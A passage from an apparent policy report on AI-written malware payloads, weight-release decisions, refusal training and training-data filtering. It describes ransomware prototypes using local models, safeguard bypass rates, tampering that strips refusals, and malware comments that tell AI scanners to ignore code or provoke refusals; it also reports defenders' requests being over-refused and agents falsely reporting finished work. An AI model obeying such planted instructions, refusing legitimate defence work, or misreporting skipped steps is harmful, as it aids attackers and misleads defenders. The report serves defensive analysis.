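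The models in the table are also far too large for an ordinary victim's computer, so only an attacker with access to a powerful server can run them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, which would take up about 1,500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. The model Ergo, with about 1.1 trillion parameters, would need 550 gigabytes.

Cost may not be much of an obstacle for such attackers. AISI estimated that one attempt at the 32-step attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices for hosted use, but an attacker who wants to avoid a provider's logs would have to pay for a server instead.

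None of these measures tracks how well small models write working payloads, so they don't show how close malware is to carrying a capable model. The tests of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters are better evidence of that.

### The case for restraint

Defenders can use the time before open models catch up with closed ones. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If Anthropic had published the weights, attackers could have used the model to look for the same flaws at the same time, and Anthropic couldn't have stopped them.

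Fasano and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of the opposite approach. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against protected Claude models. The researchers all work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells access to hosted models, so they aren't neutral. But AISI, which doesn't sell models, also reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

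With generated payloads, the case for restraint in releasing weights is strongest for small models. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach the cyber skill that OpenAI classes as high-risk. Writing a reliable payload requires much less skill. A model that could do so in 4 gigabytes of memory would remove the main practical obstacles to running a model on a victim's computer.

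The release of a compact coding assistant for laptops could go almost unnoticed, because governments and the press pay most attention to the largest models and a small one looks harmless by comparison. Many more people would use it legitimately than for attacks, so withholding it is hard to justify on the present evidence.

### The case for release

Defenders need local models too. A company investigating a break-in may have to examine confidential documents, source code and logs that it isn't allowed to send to a provider. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes this as a reason to run an open-weight model internally, though the company then has to handle access controls and monitoring itself. An analyst can also ask a local model about malware without triggering a provider's safeguards.

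Independent research also depends on open weights. Raz and colleagues relied on open models for their ransomware prototype, and Hortea and colleagues could test their small models only because the developers had published them. Other researchers can repeat an experiment years later if the weights are fixed, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time. Without this research, defenders would know much less about what generated payloads look like.

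The benefits extend well beyond security. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for openness, but the example shows that small local models are valuable for reasons unrelated to their developers' profits. The marginal-risk framework doesn't weigh such benefits against the harm, and Kapoor and colleagues state that it isn't a complete method for deciding whether to release a model.

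One developer withholding its weights would also have a limited effect, which can be estimated roughly from Raschka's figures. If Moonshot had kept the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro private, people could still have downloaded Ergo on December 3. The lag would have been at most 177 days instead of 93, so withholding the weights would have set back the best public model by no more than 84 days. For routine file-handling code, the setback would have been close to zero, because much older and smaller models can write it.

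This argument is weaker for a developer that is far ahead. In April 2026, no open-weight model could match Claude Mythos Preview, and withholding it gave defenders several extra months. The argument also becomes circular if every developer uses it, since each then releases its weights because the others will.

If generated payloads were the only concern, the case for releasing a model's weights would currently be stronger than the case for withholding them. Withholding a large model would deprive defenders and researchers of a useful tool, while attackers would lose little. A developer whose model is also unusually good at finding security flaws can't decide on this basis alone, because releasing the weights makes all the model's abilities available.

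### Tests that would help with the decision

A useful test would measure how often a model writes working file-handling scripts on ordinary office hardware. The tasks can be harmless, such as sorting or converting dummy files on an isolated machine, because they require much the same programming skills as malicious ones. Testers should use the compressed version that people will run and record how long each script takes to generate, since a model that needs ten minutes per script is of limited use to malware.

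The testers should then give the same tasks to the best public models of similar size. Detecting small differences takes many attempts. To distinguish a success rate of 84% from one of 80%, with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, they need about 1,440 attempts with each model. To distinguish 80% from 40%, they need about 20 with each. Ten runs per step, as in the tests of Ransomware 3.0, can reveal only very large differences.

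Wallace and colleagues trained the model further before testing it, which is worth copying. Ideally, the public models used for comparison would get the same training, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledged they didn't have the capacity to do. The developer should also decide in advance which absolute success rate would lead it to delay or cancel the release, so that a series of small increases can't exceed that rate unnoticed.

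A model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws needs its own test. NIST has published results for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which divides the development of an attack into milestones and counts the tasks in which the model reaches each one. A defender can learn more from these counts than from a single score, because they show whether the model gets stuck early or just short of a working attack.

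Tests in defended networks would show whether better code makes an attack harder to detect. The cyber ranges in AISI's July study had no active defenders and no penalty for raising alerts. For testing generated payloads, the obvious additions are an ordinary EDR product, a few decoy files, and a hand-written program for comparison.

The timing of safety tests matters as much as their design. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model for 12 days before publishing the weights. Two weeks is enough to run thousands of short scripts but probably not to fix a serious problem. A developer that finds one in that time can still withhold the weights and keep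 the model hosted.

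## What can refusal training and data filtering achieve in small models?

Refusal training makes an unmodified local model less useful to an attacker, mostly by adding failures and delays. It can't reliably stop the model from writing ordinary file-handling code for malware, because harmless programs request the same code. Filtering training data can keep specialist knowledge out of a model much more durably than refusal training can, but the best evidence for this comes from biology. Developers can't practically filter out file handling, because a coding assistant needs it.

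### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it continues a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. The developer then trains it on examples of good responses, including refusals of harmful requests. In another common method, people or a second model compare several responses to the same request, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the preferred kind more likely. The model learns to refuse requests that resemble the harmful ones in its training, including many it has never seen.

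This resemblance depends on more than single words. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected requests from people defending computer networks and tried to predict which ones models would refuse. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A predictor based only on whether a request contained attack-related words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one based on an embedding of the whole request scored 0.827.

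Refusal training also typically leaves a model with the skill to write the scripts it refuses to write. Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), describe the usual effect of such further training as a "wrapper" around what the model can already do.

Refusal training has difficulty stopping malware that generates its payload, because the malware can make the same requests as legitimate software. Suppose a backup tool and a data-stealing program both ask a local model for a script that lists the documents in a folder. If the requests have the same wording and the model is given only the text, it is equally likely to refuse either one, and more training can only raise or lower the refusal rate for both. At a rate of 10%, the data stealer gets its script nine times out of ten. Raising the rate to 90% would block most of its requests, but the backup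 tool would then fail nine times out of ten.

A local model may receive only one request at a time, while a provider of hosted models also has information such as the account's history and its other requests. In Ransomware 3.0, Raz and colleagues gave the model individual tasks and never the whole attack.

### Refusals in Ransomware 3.0

When the program in that experiment requested code to read the contents of sensitive files, the 20-billion-parameter model completed the step in 28 of 30 runs. The 120-billion-parameter model completed it in only 7 of 30, mainly because it often refused, and this difference is far too large to be due to chance.

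The refusals had little effect on the rest of the attack. In the run that Raz and colleagues recorded in detail, the larger model refused to write the code on the grounds that it would expose private data. The program repeated its request for about 12 seconds, and the model refused every time. The program then encrypted nine files from its list with a script that the same model wrote. The refusals only prevented the ransom note from mentioning what the files contained.

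The model therefore refused a step that left the victim's files intact but helped with the one that made them unusable. Its refusals depended on how each task looked in isolation, which was a poor guide to the harm the task would do.

On the industrial controller, where the program was meant to destroy files, the larger model sometimes refused too. Getting usable code often took several attempts, but the step still succeeded in all ten runs. The smaller model also needed repeated attempts at some steps, mostly because of programming mistakes.

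The smaller model's low refusal rate suggests that models small enough to run on a victim's machine may also refuse rarely, but two models from one developer are too few to show that small models generally refuse less. Large models don't necessarily refuse more, either. TechInformed reports that AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

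### What refusals still do

People who have a model's weights can remove its refusals and share the altered copy. Refusal training therefore restricts only those who use a local model as its developer released it.

That group includes intruders who use a model already on the victim's computer. They could bring an altered model instead, but it would leave traces. Refusal training in browser models and office assistants therefore has some value, even though it has no effect on an attacker's own copy.

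Refusals also make an attack less reliable. Suppose a program needs five scripts and the model has a 20% chance of refusing each request. If the program can't repeat a request, only about 33% (0.8⁵) of its runs will obtain all five. The effect is smaller if the program can repeat requests or skip a step, and Ransomware 3.0 could do both. But repeated requests take time, and an organisation that monitors the model can log each one.

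An organisation can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by training it further. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which further training on harmless data made a model more willing to answer harmful requests. A company that trains a small model on its own invoices should therefore test the refusals again before installing the model on its laptops.

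### What refusals cost defenders

Defenders also need to ask about malware, and their questions resemble an attacker's. Campbell and colleagues measured how often models refuse defenders, using 2,390 legitimate requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The three models they tested refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but the rate varied greatly between tasks.

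| What the defender wanted help with | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | None |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct refused 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so the figures may not describe current models. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague, generic advice as a refusal, which makes the rates higher than if they had counted only outright refusals, though the difference may matter little to a defender in the middle of an attack.

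Telling the model that the work was authorised didn't help. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the others. Part of this gap could be because people mention authorisation when their request sounds alarming. But when the researchers removed the statement and kept the task the same, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the statement itself seems to have made refusals more likely. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too.

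Models in the study refused 50% of requests that contained both attack-related words and a claim of authorisation. This is the study's least certain figure, because the other published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

The distrust is understandable, since anyone can type such a claim and the model can't check it. An organisation can check it outside the model, for instance with a central server that identifies which employees are security analysts and gives them a model with fewer restrictions. A model running on a single laptop usually has no such check.

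Refusals are a bigger problem for automated defence. A person can rephrase a question or look for the answer elsewhere, while an AI agent may skip the step and report that it has finished. If a model has a 34.3% chance of refusing each question about malware, the chance of at least one refusal in an investigation with five such questions is 1 − 0.657⁵, or about 88%. This is only a rough guide, because refusals within one investigation probably aren't independent. Attackers can avoid the problem by switching models, but defenders often have to use the one their employer has approved.

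### Malware that tries to provoke a refusal

Attackers have begun to use refusals against defenders. ESET's *GuardBreaker*, published in September 2026, describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used in an attack on a Ukrainian target. The script downloaded and installed a program that the group uses to deliver further malware. The attackers had put a request for help building a nuclear weapon in a comment, which is text in the code that the computer ignores. ESET concluded that they wanted an AI code scanner to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious part of the file.

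ESET explains what the comment was for but doesn't report that it worked on any scanner. The finding shows that at least one group expected its target to use AI to analyse code and thought refusals were worth exploiting.

Defenders can counter this version of the trick fairly simply by having the scanning software treat a refusal as an unfinished scan, never as a clean result, and pass the file to another tool or a person. The refusal is also suspicious, because an ordinary installation script doesn't need to mention nuclear weapons. The comment doesn't affect behavioural detection, since it does nothing when the script runs.

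Making analysis models less likely to refuse would solve only part of the problem, because attackers can also mislead them without triggering a refusal. ESET lists examples from software packages that attackers had published for developers to download. One package contained an instruction to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. Another repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before it reached the harmful script. Both exploit the fact that a language model cannot reliably separate its instructions from the material it is analysing.

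### Training meant to survive tampering

Because refusals are so easy to remove, researchers have tried to train models that keep refusing even after someone changes the weights. Some methods simulate the tampering during training so that the model learns to withstand it. Others try to disrupt how the model processes harmful requests internally, so that it produces nothing useful even if it no longer refuses.

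Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, most with up to about 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had given extra protection of this kind. The team applied nine types of tampering and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to more compliant, specific and convincing answers. They counted only cases in which the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10%.

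All 21 models, including the five with extra protection, failed against at least one type of tampering. Each model's highest score after tampering was above 0.74.

This is much worse than the developers of such defences tend to report. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found papers on new defences often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each a small adjustment of the parameters. The best defences resisted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. One explanation is that developers test a defence mainly against the attacks they had in mind when they designed it.

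A defence that survives most types of tampering could still discourage someone with little time or skill. But once a capable person shares an altered copy, everyone else can use it without doing any of the work. Biasini's attacker, for example, only had to find an "uncensored" model to switch to.

The score measures how an answer reads, and a convincing script can still fail when it runs, so the results do not show that the altered models could write working payloads. Hossain and colleagues also found that without the 10% limit, some models appeared more harmful but had lost so much ability that they might have little practical use. This matters most for very small models, which often can't write working code even before anyone alters them.

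### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Filtering works at an earlier stage than refusal training, which teaches a model to withhold something it knows. The developer removes the relevant documents from the training data so that the model never learns their contents.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, software flagged training documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which cut about 8% of the documents from the main training stage. A milder filter used a second model to check the flagged documents in the final stage and keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

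The filtered models scored about as low as guessing on one of the two tests of biological threat knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then trained the models on the kind of text they had removed, to see how quickly the models would learn it. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of this text, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after training. Those methods suppress knowledge that is still in the model, whereas a filtered model has to learn it for the first time.

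O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection this offers. The extra training took about 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors, and someone who could do that could probably train for longer. The researchers expect obtaining good training material to be the greater obstacle, because specialist text is expensive to collect. The public research dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

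A filtered model can also use information supplied with the question. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on the test when given a passage containing the answer. A second defence, which disrupted the model's processing of such material, helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied passages when both were used together.

The experiment covered only biology, mostly through multiple-choice questions, and the models were weaker than other open-weight models of their size. It is still strong evidence that filtering can work for a well-defined body of specialist knowledge. How well this applies to programming depends on how much the two kinds of knowledge have in common.

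### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI has published one of the few direct measurements for cybersecurity. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage, in which the model practises and receives rewards for success (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Moonshot removed the security material from both stages but kept the general coding tasks.

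It then gave models the source code of real software with recently disclosed flaws, along with a short hint, and counted how many flaws they could turn into working attacks within three attempts. Constantin reports the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

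Moonshot's removal of material on hacking from the training data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version trained with that material had scored 57.2 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, and removing it reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. The rest of the improvement presumably came from the general training that also made the model a better programmer.

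The filtering also began late. Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the model started with whatever K3 had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the beginning. Earlier filtering might have lowered the score more, but it would have required training a model with almost 3 trillion parameters from scratch.

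Moonshot ran the test itself on the model as released, so the 9.5 points measure the effect of filtering before anyone has tried to reverse it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights are now on Hugging Face, so other people can train the model on the material Moonshot removed.

### Why ordinary coding skill is harder to filter

Finding and exploiting software flaws is a recognisable subject with its own articles, tools and exercises, but most of the code in a generated payload doesn't belong to any such subject. Backup software also lists a user's files, reads them and sends copies to a server. Encryption tools scramble readable documents and replace the originals, and privacy tools overwrite files before deleting them. These operations appear in millions of harmless programs, manuals and beginners' tutorials.

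If a developer removed every piece of known malware from the training data, the model would still learn the operations malware uses from harmless code. It would also learn to combine them, since writing useful programs consists largely of combining familiar operations in new ways. To prevent the model from writing a script that encrypts a folder, the developer would have to remove so much material on files and encryption that the model would fail at everyday office tasks.

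O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as scientific facts about dangerous viruses. It seems to do little about general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. In two other studies, models trained on data without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data, perhaps because a model needs some familiarity with harmful requests to recognise them.

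File handling is a kind of knowledge, but it isn't confined to a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues hope that needing specialist biology text, which may be expensive, will slow an attacker. That obstacle is missing here because anyone can download examples of file-handling code for free.

Filtering could still be worthwhile for a small coding assistant. Its developer might remove collections of malware and material on exploiting flaws, which few of its users need. This should make the model less helpful with break-ins, though the Kimi result suggests the effect would be limited, and it would do little to stop the model from writing routine payloads. Filtering would also make the model less useful to defenders, because a model that has seen no malware will probably be worse at recognising it.

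They could recover some of that ability by using filtering's main weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company offering a hosted model could train it without sensitive knowledge and give trusted users access to a separate database. An organisation could do much the same on its own server by giving all employees a filtered model and letting only its security analysts open a malware reference collection.
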